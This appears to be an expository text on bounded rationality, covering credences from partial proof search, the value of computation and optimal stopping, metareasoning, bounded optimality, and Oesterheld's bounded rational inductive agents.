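Suppose the premises are "A or B" and "not A", and the conclusion is "B". Adding the negation "not B" gives three clauses:

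- A or B
- not A
- not B

A path takes one literal from each clause, so there are two paths here: "A, not A, not B" and "B, not A, not B". Each contains a statement and its negation, so its literals can't all be true, and the path is called closed. Since every path is closed, the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false, and B follows from them.

Without the premise "not A", one of the two remaining paths is "A, not B". This path contains no contradiction, so it is open and describes a counterexample in which A is true and B is false. The program can stop as soon as it finds an open path, but it has to close every path to confirm that a conclusion follows.

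With n clauses of m literals each, there are m^n paths. Twenty clauses of three literals give 3^20 paths, or about 3.5 billion. If the literals the program has taken from the first five clauses already contain a contradiction, it can discard every path that begins with them without visiting each one. That removes 3^15 paths, about 14 million, or 1/243 of the total.

Because the total is known in advance, the program can track the share it has searched. Horvitz and Klein chose the matrix method for this reason. Some other provers, such as those based on a method called resolution, keep deriving new statements until they reach a contradiction, and the number derived so far gives little idea of how close they are to finishing.

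### From the share searched to a credence

Let w be the claim that the conclusion follows from the premises. Let S be the evidence that the program has searched a certain share of the paths and found none open. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | S) = p(S | w) p(w) / [p(S | w) p(w) + p(S | not w) p(not w)]

Here p(w) is the prior, the credence in w before the search starts, and p(S | w) is the probability of getting this far without an open path if w is true. If w is true, there are no open paths to find, so p(S | w) = 1 at every point before the search ends. Since p(not w) = 1 − p(w), the formula becomes

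p(w | S) = p(w) / [p(w) + p(S | not w)(1 − p(w))]

The agent can compute its credence in w from the prior, which Horvitz and Klein take from experience with similar problems, and the share of false claims that would have survived the search so far. At the start this share is 1, so the credence equals the prior. As the search goes far enough to catch more false claims, the share falls and the credence in a surviving claim rises. If the program finds an open path, w is false and the credence drops to 0.

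The agent can't expect searching to make it more confident of w. A claim gains credence if the search finds no counterexample and may lose all of it if the search finds one. On average, these changes cancel out. This improves on the robot's maximum-entropy scheme, in which a trivial theorem could make the right digit look less likely.

### The experiment with 750 problems

Horvitz and Klein measured the two numbers by running their program on 750 random problems. Each problem had 20 clauses of three literals, built from four basic statements. For each clause, the generator picked three different statements at random and negated each with probability 1/2.

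The number of clauses affects how informative such a test is. The program quickly closes every path when there are very many clauses, because contradictions are common, and soon finds an open path when there are very few. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque had earlier found that the hardest problems tend to come from settings where about half the problems have an open path.

In this set, 30% of the problems had no open path, so the prior was 0.3. Among the problems with an open path, the program had not yet found one in 20% of cases after searching 40% of the paths. Therefore

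p(w | S) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.68

Horvitz and Klein then ran the same problems with a heuristic, a rule of thumb for guiding the search. The program inspected the literals in the whole problem and reordered those within each clause before it began. After 40% of the search, only 8% of the false claims survived:

p(w | S) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.08 × 0.7) = 0.84

The paper's text labels 0.08 as p(S | w). This must be a misprint for p(S | not w), because p(S | w) is 1 until the search ends.

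Converting the percentages into numbers of problems makes the calculation easier to follow.

| Point in the search | True claims | False claims not yet refuted | Credence in a surviving claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 225 | 525 | 0.30 |
| 40%, original order | 225 | 105 | 0.68 |
| 40%, reordered | 225 | 42 | 0.84 |
| End | 225 | 0 | 1 |

Reordering the search finds counterexamples sooner, so a failure to find one is stronger evidence that none exists. This raises the agent's credence in a claim that survives, although it doesn't change whether the claim is true. An agent that switches to a better search method therefore needs new data on how often false claims survive. If it kept using the figure of 0.2, its credence in claims that had survived 40% of the reordered search would be too low.

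How strongly an unfinished search for divisors suggests that a number is prime depends on which divisors have been tried. A random number N near the trillionth prime has a prior probability of about 1/31 of being prime. A complete search would try dividing N by about 380,000 smaller primes. The 25 primes below 100 are less than 0.01% of these, but only about 9% of the non-primes near N are divisible by none of them. If none of them divides N, the agent's credence that N is prime rises from about 0.03 to about 0.27. If the agent had started with the 25 largest of the 380,000 primes, almost every non-prime would have passed the test, so passing it would hardly have changed the agent's credence.

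Some unfinished checks provide no useful evidence. If the robot has counted 40% of the primes up to the trillionth, it has made progress towards the answer, but the count so far doesn't favour any of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. A search for counterexamples, by contrast, can eliminate a wrong answer at any point.

### How confident the agent must be to answer

A credence of 0.68 may or may not be high enough to act on, depending on the costs of a mistake. Horvitz and Klein consider a choice between two actions, such as fighting and fleeing, where the better one depends on whether w is true. Let u(A, w) be the utility of action A if w is true, and u(A, not w) its utility if w is false. With credence p in w, the two actions have equal expected utility when

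p × u(A₁, w) + (1 − p) × u(A₁, not w) = p × u(A₂, w) + (1 − p) × u(A₂, not w)

Suppose that A₁ is better if w is true and A₂ is better if it is false. Write G for the advantage of A₁ over A₂ when w is true, and L for its disadvantage when w is false:

G = u(A₁, w) − u(A₂, w)

L = u(A₂, not w) − u(A₁, not w)

The equation then reduces to pG = (1 − p)L, and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = L / (L + G)

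Above this credence the agent should take A₁, and below it A₂.

Suppose the agent gains 1 if it asserts w and w is true, loses 3 if it asserts w and w is false, and gets 0 if it declines to answer. Then G is 1 and L is 3, so the threshold is 0.75. With the original search order, the agent's credence after 40% of the search is 0.68, so it should decline. With the reordered search, its credence is 0.84, so it should assert w.

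The problem counts from the experiment confirm this. If the agent asserted every claim that survived 40% of the original search, it would be right 225 times and wrong 105 times, and would score 225 − 315 = −90. After the reordered search, it would still be right 225 times but wrong only 42 times, and would score 225 − 126 = +99.

The robot's cookie game has no penalty for a wrong answer, so L is 0 and the threshold is 0. The robot should therefore name a digit even with a credence of only 1/4. If it lost a third of a cookie for a wrong answer, the threshold would rise to 1/4 and the robot would be indifferent between guessing and staying silent.

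Passing a quick test can also raise an agent's credence enough to justify answering. Suppose that the right factors of 82,717 are worth £100 and a wrong pair costs £20. The agent should then propose a pair only if its credence that the pair is right exceeds 20/120, or about 0.17. If a pair has passed only the last-digit test, that credence is about 0.04, so the agent should not propose it. Once the pair has also passed casting out nines, the credence rises to about 0.20, and proposing the pair is worth the risk.

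For a question with several possible answers, Horvitz and Klein use the ordinary expected-utility rule. All of this assumes the agent must act now. Whether it should search further instead also depends on how much it would lose by waiting.

### Where the method is less reliable

The decision in the example is sensitive to the prior. If 20% of false claims survive, a prior of 0.375 is enough to raise the credence to 0.75, so an agent that started at 0.4 instead of 0.3 would assert w without the reordering. In Horvitz and Klein's trials, the share of problems with no open path ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the settings.

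For random problems, an agent can estimate the prior by generating more of them. The questions people put to a theorem prover are harder to sample. People may mostly submit claims they already believe, which would raise the prior. Counterexamples to their false claims may also be unusually hard to find, because they would have noticed the obvious ones. Horvitz and Klein suggest basing the prior on the source, size and structure of the problem, but the agent still has to decide which past problems are similar enough to count.

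The test problems were also very small. Four basic statements can be true or false in only 16 combinations, and checking each combination against 20 clauses takes at most 320 steps. An agent solving such a problem would hardly need to act before finishing the search. The experiment shows how to calculate the credence, but not how well the method works on problems too large to finish.

An agent without such data would need a model of how false claims survive. Horvitz and Klein offer one that treats the paths as independent. If O of the N paths are open and the program has searched a share s of them, the probability that it has missed every open path is approximately

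p(S | not w) ≈ (1 − O/N) × (1 − O/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − O/(N − sN + 1))

If two of ten paths are open and four are searched at random, the probability of finding no open path is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 = 1/3. When the total number of paths N is large and the number of open paths O is small, this probability is close to (1 − s)^O, where s is the fraction of paths searched.

Paths are not independent, since many share most of their literals. Suppose a counterexample makes one literal true in ten of the clauses and two literals true in the other ten. Choosing any true literal from each clause gives an open path, so this counterexample produces 2^10 = 1,024 open paths. If these were scattered independently among the 3.5 billion paths, the first 1% of the search would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of missing them all. In the experiment, however, the first 40% of the search found no counterexample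 for 20% of the false claims.

Horvitz and Klein recognise this problem and propose treating groups of similar paths as the units, assuming that each group is equally likely to contain an open path. The original search would then match about three independent groups with an open path (0.6³ ≈ 0.22), and the reordered search about five (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). But reordering the literals within a clause doesn't change the number of open paths. It changes only how soon the program reaches them, which a model based on random order leaves out. The figures of 0.68 and 0.84 avoid this difficulty because they come from measured survival rates, not from the model.

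The method is harder to apply to first-order logic, which can express general claims about objects, such as "every number has a successor". The basic statements in the experiment had no internal structure, so the number of paths was known from the start. In first-order logic, a prover applies general claims to particular objects as it works, and each application can enlarge the search space. It may therefore be impossible to tell whether 1,000 closed paths are most of the search or a tiny part of it.

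Horvitz and Klein suggest that the agent could assign a probability distribution to the size of the space, using features of the problem and information from the search itself. Suppose the agent thinks a space of 2,500 paths and one of 10,000 are equally likely, whether or not w is true. Then 1,000 closed paths are either 40% or 10% of the search. If w being false would mean three independent open paths, the search would have missed all three with a probability of about 0.22 in the smaller space and 0.73 in the larger one, or 0.47 on average. With a prior of 0.3, the agent's credence in w would be about 0.48, compared with about 0.66 if it knew the space was the smaller one. Horvitz and Klein left finding such distributions for real first-order problems to later research.

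## Deciding when to stop thinking and answer

An agent with an unfinished search can answer now or keep searching. More searching may lead to a better answer, but delay usually has drawbacks, so the agent has to weigh the likely improvement against them.

### The value of computation

Horvitz and Klein define the expected value of computation as the expected utility of acting after some further computing, minus the expected utility of acting now. The net value also subtracts the cost of the delay. If the computation has several possible results r, then

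net value = Σ p(r) × EU(best action after r) − EU(best action now) − cost

Further computation can be worthwhile only if at least one possible result would change what the agent does. Leaving aside the time and resources it uses, it can't have negative expected value for an agent whose credences stay the same on average as it thinks, because the agent can always ignore the result.

Reasoning may have disadvantages besides the time it takes. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, separates the value of the resulting action from the disadvantages of the reasoning used to choose it. For example, a doctor who consults a diagnostic program may lose time while it runs and may dislike being unable to follow its reasoning.

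For proof search, Horvitz and Klein give a version that looks one path ahead:

NV(S, 1) = p(H) × max u(A, not w, t) + [1 − p(H)] × U(S, 1) − U(S, 0)

As before, w is the claim that the conclusion follows, and S is the evidence from the search so far. H is the event that the next path is open, which would refute w and end the search. The agent would then take A, the best action when w is false, after a delay t. If the path is closed, the agent takes the best action for its new credence, with expected utility U(S, 1). U(S, 0) is the expected utility of acting now. The loss from delay has no separate term because the utilities after the search already include it.

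To evaluate a search of up to x more paths, the agent adds up the cases in which the search ends at the first path, the second, and so on, and then the case in which it finds nothing:

NV(S, x) = Σ p(H_j) × max u(A, not w, t_j) + [1 − Σ p(H_j)] × U(S, x) − U(S, 0)

Here H_j is the event that the jth additional path is the first open one, t_j is the delay up to that point, and the sums run from j = 1 to x.

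### When finishing the search pays

The agent in the earlier example gains 1 for asserting a true claim, loses 3 for asserting a false one and gets 0 for declining. If it finishes the search, it will assert w when w is true and decline when w is false. If its credence in w is p, finishing therefore has an expected utility of p minus the utility lost by searching.

At a credence of 0.68, the agent's best immediate action is to decline, which is worth 0. Finishing the search is worth 0.68 − c, where c is the utility lost by searching, so the agent should finish if c is below 0.68. At a credence of 0.84, asserting w immediately is worth 0.84 − 3 × 0.16 = 0.36. Finishing is worth 0.84 − c, so the agent should finish only if c is below 0.48.

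The more confident agent has less reason to continue, because it is already likely to act correctly. For a credence p below the threshold of 0.75, finishing is worth p, not counting the effort it takes. Above the threshold, finishing improves on asserting immediately by 3(1 − p), the expected loss from false claims. The value of finishing is therefore greatest at 0.75, where the agent is indifferent between asserting and declining.

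The relevant amount of computation is an average, because the search may end early if w is false. An agent that always assumes a full search will overestimate the computation needed and may stop too soon.

### Why looking one step ahead misleads

Suppose the next step of the search would raise the agent's credence from 0.68 to 0.72 if it found no counterexample. The agent would still decline at 0.72, and it would also decline if the step found a counterexample. The step can't change the agent's action, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would assign the step no value and stop searching.

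Now suppose that four more steps would complete the search and that each of the five steps lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05. The table compares plans of different lengths. Under each plan, the agent stops early if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise takes the best action at the end.

| Steps planned | Credence if the claim survives | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
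| 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

In the third row, the claim survives with probability 0.68/0.80 = 0.85, and asserting it would then be worth 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.20, so the expected payoff is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. An agent that looked two steps ahead would also stop, although the full search is worth 0.46 more than declining. Horvitz and Klein gave their formula for several paths because of this danger of stopping too early.

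An agent can avoid the mistake by working backwards from the last step. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which concerns programs that learn how much to compute before acting, gives the rule for a limited number of steps:

F_d = max(W_d, F_{d+1} − c)

After d steps, W_d is the value of stopping and F_d is the value of the best available choice. The value lost by taking a step is c. The agent should stop when W_d is at least F_{d+1} − c. In the example, the agent has to average F_{d+1} over the possible results of the next step. Its best continuation is worth 0.85 at a credence of 0.90, 0.71 at 0.80, 0.62 at 0.76, 0.54 at 0.72 and 0.46 at 0.68, which in each case is more than the value of stopping at that point.

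This rule also compares stopping with taking one more step, but the value of the next state already includes the best later decisions, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains for a model of memory search. That model has few enough states for an exact calculation, but most searches have far more. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) derives a similar rule for search in general and presents it as an ideal, without assuming that anyone can solve the equations efficiently.

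### Keeping an answer ready

An anytime algorithm can return its current best answer whenever someone interrupts it, and it tends to find better answers with more time. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example in which quality rises quickly at first and then levels off, while the loss from waiting grows steadily. The net value peaks after about 2.5 units of time. An agent that waits longer than 4.3 units would have done better to give its first guess. In practice, quality tends to rise in jumps, and the agent may not know its deadline.

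The robot benefits from keeping an answer ready. Let q be the probability that it can finish counting the primes within ten seconds. If it must choose between counting and guessing, counting wins the cookie with probability q and guessing wins it with probability 1/4, so it should count only if q exceeds 1/4. If it can count and still say "7" at the last moment, its chance rises to q + (1 − q)/4. With q = 0.2, that is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for counting without a ready answer and 0.25 for guessing immediately. The robot loses nothing by using the time before a fixed deadline, so it should keep counting until it has only enough time left to speak.

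Protos, an earlier system that Horvitz and Klein describe, applied these ideas to emergency and intensive-care medicine. It calculated upper and lower bounds on a probability that the treatment decision depended on, then narrowed them. It stopped when further calculation no longer had positive net value, even if the bounds were still some way apart.

### Choosing which computation to do

An agent may also have several ways to continue thinking. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to do and when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a method for this in the 1980s, which Russell summarises in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). The agent divides its deliberation into small steps, takes the step with the highest expected value, and repeats this until further computation has negative value. He reports good performance in game-playing and single-agent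 search problems.

An agent can save more computation if it thinks in smaller steps. Their first game-playing programs generated every possible reply to a move as a single step. Russell's later version could stop after any reply, so it could skip the rest once one reply showed that the move was worthless.

In Russell and Wefald's ideal definition, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents it, a computation's value includes the benefit of continuing optimally afterwards, minus the penalty for running the whole sequence. Programs usually estimate this value by looking only one step ahead. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove that the optimal policy continues whenever the one-step estimate favors continuing, but may also continue when the estimate favors stopping. An agent can safely stop if the one-step estimate favors stopping both now and in every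 state the agent could reach later. The five-step search doesn't meet this condition, because one more step is worth taking at a credence of 0.76.

Hay and colleagues also show that an optimal policy performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information is worth 0.68 and each computation costs 0.05, an optimal agent performs at most 13.6 computations on average, but it may perform many more for a particular decision.

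Suppose a player is choosing between two moves in a game. The first wins half the time. The second wins either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and the player considers these equally likely. It can simulate games that begin with the second move. A simulated win followed by a loss leaves its credences unchanged. If each simulation carries a suitable penalty, the best policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of wins and losses differ by two.

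Suppose a win is worth 1 and each simulation costs 0.006. Learning the second move's true winning rate would raise the player's chance of winning from 1/2 to 7/12, a gain about equal to the cost of 14 simulations. The player needs only 3.6 simulations on average. But two simulations return it to its starting beliefs with probability 4/9, the chance of one win and one loss in either order. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, which appears to be a slip.) In about one case in 290, the player will be back where it started after 14 simulations, which together cost more than the information was worth. It should still continue, because it can't recover that cost and its prospects are the same as at the start.

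The best computation can also depend on an option that the computation doesn't examine. In another of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Examining either option reveals its value but lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. If a third option is known to be worth 0, the agent should examine option 1 first. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with option 2, because it can now take the third option if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25. An agent therefore can't always find the best computation by giving each one a fixed score and picking the highest.

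### Stopping rules for language models

Language models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and recent work applies optimal stopping to these chains. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) shows that no fixed length is optimal if another step would help in some states but not in others, so the stopping rule must depend on the reasoning so far.

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites Hammar and colleagues, who studied models that repeatedly revise their own answers and derived a stopping threshold that doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. That result can't hold for every kind of search. In the five-step example, an agent at 0.68 should continue if all five steps are available but stop if only the first is. The paper also cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when several questions share a limit on text,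 reasoning models respond weakly to how many points each question is worth.

Some monitoring programs learn to estimate the share of continuations from a given point that end in a correct answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that deciding when to stop also requires an estimate of how good the answer would be if the model stopped there. If 90% of continuations end correctly and the present answer is right with probability 0.9, thinking further gains nothing on average. If the present answer is instead right with probability 0.5, continuing could raise the probability of a correct answer by 0.4. The paper also finds that averages over the reasoning chains still running at each length exaggerate how much long thinking harms an answer.

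*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses the value of computation to suggest possible explanations for why people quickly give up on some problems that models keep working on. A person may judge that more work has little value, while a model's training may reward features of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Alternatively, the expected gain in accuracy may be the same for both but valued differently. The paper proposes assigning reasoning budgets at random to measure how much it helps to keep computing.

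### The regress

To decide whether to continue, the agent in the five-step example had to estimate its future credences and the costs of five plans. That calculation also takes time. If it cost more than 0.46, even the best plan would leave the agent worse off than declining immediately. The agent could first estimate whether the calculation was worth doing, but that estimate would also take time, and so on without end.

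An agent too limited to find the best action may also be too limited to find the best way of looking for one. A theory that lets the agent choose the best way of thinking without using any time or computation therefore seems inconsistent. Russell and Subramanian add in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that deciding what to compute is often harder than solving the original problem.

### Cheap rules

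An agent can avoid the regress by following a rule without calculating whether the rule is worthwhile. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) distinguishes explicitly rational choices, which an agent reaches by comparing alternatives, from implicitly rational ones, which are the best available however the agent made them. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with similar tastes may choose well with almost no thought. Schwarz makes the same point about habits and plans in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The standard theory requires an agent to choose an act with the highest expected utility, but not to calculate that utility.

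A designer can set a rule in advance for when an agent should finish a search. In Horvitz and Klein's experiment, asserting all 267 claims that survived 40% of the reordered search would score 99 points. Finishing every search would score 225, before any deduction for the work. The difference is 126 points, or about 0.47 per claim, so the designer could program the agent to finish the search whenever the average deduction for the remaining work is less than 0.47 points.

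The agent can apply this rule almost instantly, but the rule may work badly if the questions change. If nearly all the claims the agent faced were true, finishing would prevent fewer errors and the limit of 0.47 would be too high. To notice this, the agent would have to monitor its own results, which takes effort, as did working out the rule.

### Lipman's fixed point

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) addresses the regress. In his example, an agent chooses between two actions. One pays $100. The other pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. If the agent gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, both actions are worth $100 on average. Knowing whether the number is prime before choosing would raise the average to $150, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $50 to find out.

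But the agent may not know whether its calculator can handle the number. It could buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language, but it may be unsure how useful these would be. Lipman represents this as a series of levels. The first contains the actions, the second adds ways of choosing an action, and the third adds ways of choosing among those ways. The agent may be uncertain about the options each new level adds.

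He then looks for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every available way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those same options. Going through all the finite levels isn't always enough. A procedure might use a computation from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, and so on without limit. No finite level contains this procedure, so Lipman continues the series beyond all the finite levels, using the infinite numbers of set theory. He proves that the series eventually reaches a fixed point, assuming that no single computation can reveal too many aspects of the agent's uncertainty at once.

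The theorist uses this series of levels to describe completely the agent's options as the agent perceives them. The agent doesn't have to work through the levels itself. Lipman argues that once the description is complete, the theorist must assume that the agent takes the option it perceives as best. The finite levels are enough if each computation has only finitely many possible outputs, the number of steps is limited, and one computation can reveal only finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty. The robot, with its ten seconds, meets these conditions.

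Lipman's result answers Savage's worry about paradox by showing that a theory can include the effort of thinking at every level and remain consistent. But it gives the agent little advice. An agent wrongly convinced that the 500-digit number was prime would take the $100 without checking, and in the model this would be the best choice, judged by the agent's own beliefs. The model takes the agent's first impressions as given, so it doesn't solve the robot's problem, which was to find credences worth acting on.

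### Charging for the program's work

In *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2010), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass treat the agent's options as programs instead of actions. A program's utility depends on its output and on the resources it uses, such as running time. In the example with payoffs of 1, −3 and 0, "decline immediately" and "finish the search, then answer" would be two programs. At a credence of 0.68, the second would have a higher expected utility if the search reduced utility by less than 0.68.

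This model includes a penalty for thinking in the ordinary calculation of expected utility, so a quick program can beat one that always gives the right answer. But choosing among the programs carries no penalty, so the regress returns if the agent must work out for itself which program is best.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian assign that choice to the agent's designer. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and C a class of environments, each with a probability p(E). Let V(l, M, E) be the utility of everything that happens when program l runs on M in environment E. The value of l for the whole class is

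V(l, M, C) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

A program is bounded-optimal for M and C if no other program in L_M has a higher value V. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so V already accounts for the harm done by delay. A chess program that always found the perfect move but ran out of time would lose its games and score badly.

If a machine can hold only finitely many programs, at least one of them meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score against a given set of opponents. Russell and Subramanian admit they can't say which.

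They do find bounded-optimal programs for simpler tasks. In one example, an agent has three procedures for answering a question, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline signal is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds, and the agent then gives the best answer it has. The slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 5-second procedure alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. The designer can work this out once, so the agent never has to consider when to stop.

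Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters and must sort each letter before the next arrives. It could use 40 recognition programs with different running times. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of programs achieved about 7% more utility than the best single program. The advantage grew when arrival times varied more.

### The asymptotic form

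Exact bounded optimality is a demanding standard, since a tiny saving in running time could disqualify a program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n, C) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment in C of complexity n. Let kM be the same machine running k times faster. The program l has the property in the worst case if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀,

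V*(l, kM, n, C) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, C)

The same k must work for every comparison, so that l on a machine k times faster does at least as well as any other program on all sufficiently complex environments. A second version gives l more memory instead of more speed. The average-case version requires a k such that V(l, kM, C) ≥ V(l′, M, C) for every l′.

With this weaker standard, one program can handle many kinds of time pressure. The program runs the best method for a deadline of 1 second, then 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer it finds. Suppose the true deadline is 7 seconds. The runs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds take 15 seconds in total, but a machine four times as fast completes them in under 4. In general, a fourfold increase in speed is enough to match a method designed for the actual deadline. The program still needs a signal when the deadline arrives. If there is no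 deadline but each second of delay reduces the benefit of answering, it needs a threshold for when an answer is good enough to stop.

### Does the designer face the same problem?

The designer also has limited time and can't try all 2^(2^26) chess programs. Bounded optimality therefore doesn't end the regress for the designer, because deciding how long to look for a better program is itself a problem of when to stop thinking.

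Designing a stopping rule in advance can greatly reduce the work needed per question, because the designer works before the deadline begins and the rule can be used many times. If finding a rule takes work equivalent to 50 units of utility and the rule gains 0.1 per question, the gains match that work after 500 questions. An agent that did the same work for a single question would have a net loss of 49.9 units.

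Some design problems are also easy. If the deadline is known, the designer of the three-procedure agent only has to pick the best procedure that finishes in time. If it is uncertain, Russell and Subramanian give methods for finding the best sequence of procedures, although the computation required may grow quickly when the probabilities follow no simple pattern. They prove nothing comparable for designers who must search through all possible programs.

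Bounded optimality helps little when the class contains only one question. The bounded-optimal program for finding the last digit of the trillionth prime prints "3" at once, but a designer would have to count the primes to know that. For a large class of similar questions, a designer can look for a method that does well on average, without knowing each answer. This requires estimates of how long each method takes, how good its answers are and how often each kind of question arises. If the designer doesn't have them, the agent may have to learn them from experience.

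## Learning which methods of answering keep their promises

A designer who doesn't know how well each method of answering works can have the agent try different methods over a long series of questions and record the rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues set a standard for doing this well. Each method gives an answer and an estimate of the reward for it. The agent may keep ignoring a method with attractive estimates only if its own tests show that the actual rewards fall short of those estimates.

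### Recommendations and promises

In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compares this to someone putting five boxes on your table every day and letting you pick one. You see the reward for that box but never learn the rewards for the others. The options can be candidate answers to a mathematical question, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

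In each round, the agent chooses an option and gives an estimate e_t of the reward it will get. A hypothesis is a program that also recommends an option in each round and estimates the resulting reward. Its estimate, a number p_t between 0 and 1, is called its promise. For example, a hypothesis might recommend "7" and promise 0.25 whenever the question is about the last digit of a large prime, and promise 0 on all other questions.

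The standard is relative to a list of hypotheses that the agent considers. The list could contain every program of up to 8 megabytes, or every program whose running time in round t stays within a given limit.

### The two requirements

The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit. After T rounds, its average overestimation is

(1/T) × Σ (e_t − r_t)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. For every margin ε above 0, however small, there must be a round after which this average stays at or below ε. The agent may underestimate as much as it likes.

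The other requirement, coverage, concerns the hypotheses. The agent rejects a hypothesis in round t if p_t > e_t, meaning that the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to get. A test of the hypothesis is a round in which the agent takes the option it recommends. If M is a set of tests, the hypothesis's record after T rounds is

R_T = Σ (r_t − p_t)

where the sum runs over the tests in M up to round T. A record of −5 means that the tests have paid 5 less in total than the hypothesis promised.

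The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or if the record R_T tends to minus infinity as T runs through the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. A bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, covers every hypothesis on its list and does not overestimate.

Suppose a hypothesis always promises 0.9 and its recommendations pay 0.5 on average. After 100 tests its record will be about −40. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis, but the agent can't permanently reject it after those tests. Rejection requires the record to keep falling, so the agent must keep testing the hypothesis from time to time. A hypothesis that promises less than the agent expects needs no tests. For example, if the options pay 1/3 and 2/3, and a hypothesis recommends the first and promises 1/3, an agent that expects 2/3 can ignore it without ever rejecting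 it in this sense.

### Betting on the digits of pi

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the requirements with a repeated version of the choice between a remote digit of pi and a sure payment. In round t, one option pays the binary digit of pi at position 2^t, which is 0 or 1. The other pays a known amount x_t between 0 and 1. The position reaches about 10^15 by round 50, so an agent with limited time soon can't calculate the digit. If the digits look like fair coin tosses to such an agent, it should take the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the sure payment when it is above.

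The ban on overestimation isn't enough to produce this behaviour. An agent could always take the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. Its estimates and rewards would both average 1/2. It could also take x_t every round and use the previous round's reward as its estimate.

We can now add the hypothesis "take x, expect x" to the agent's list. This hypothesis always delivers exactly what it promises, so its record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it. Because the record never falls without bound, the agent may reject the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least x_t, and because the agent can't overestimate on average, its average reward must be at least the average of x_t. The agent could still achieve that by always taking x_t, even when x_t is 0.1.

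The hypothesis "take the digit, expect just under 1/2" rules this out. Let its promise be 1/2 − ε. If the agent's tests are unrelated to the digits, the average reward is 1/2, so the record rises by about ε per test. Over infinitely many tests, the record would go to plus infinity, so the agent again has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis more than finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 1/2 − ε. If its list contains such hypotheses for arbitrarily small values of ε, its estimate can't remain below 1/2 by any fixed amount.

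Without the small margin, the record of a hypothesis that promised exactly 1/2 would drift up and down like a gambler's winnings at a fair game, and an agent might reject it each time the record reached a new low. With a margin of 0.01, bad luck can still lower the record for a while, but the steady gain eventually outweighs it.

Together, these hypotheses force the agent's estimate up to the larger of x_t and 1/2, and the ban on overestimation forces its average reward up to the same level. If x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, always taking x_t earns 0.5 on average, while the best rule earns 0.5 when x_t is 0.3 and 0.7 when x_t is 0.7, for an average of 0.6. An agent that can't predict the digits can reach 0.6 only by following that rule in almost every round. If x_t is always 0.6, the agent will take the sure payment in almost every round.

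Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the agent follows the rule in a share of rounds that tends to 1. Strictly, this also requires that x_t does not approach 1/2. If x_t were 1/2 − 1/t, an agent that always took the sure payment would choose wrongly every time, but its average loss would tend to 0.

### Why a method has to promise a reward

Oesterheld and colleagues show that trying each method for a while and then preferring the one that received more reward can fail when an agent tests different methods on different questions. Suppose each option is a number, which is also the reward for choosing it. One method always picks the largest number. The other picks the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2.

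If the agent tries the first method on options worth 0.2 and 0.4, it earns 0.4. If it tries the second on options worth 0.6 and 0.9, it earns 0.6. If it always tests them on such unequal problems, the second method will keep the higher average even though it is worse.

A method can promise less on harder questions, so their difficulty doesn't count against it. The first method can promise 0.4 on the problem with low rewards and 0.9 on the one with high rewards, and it will keep both promises. An agent that expects 0.6 when its options yield 0.6 and 0.9 is rejecting a hypothesis that has always kept its promises, so it isn't a BRIA if it does this infinitely often.

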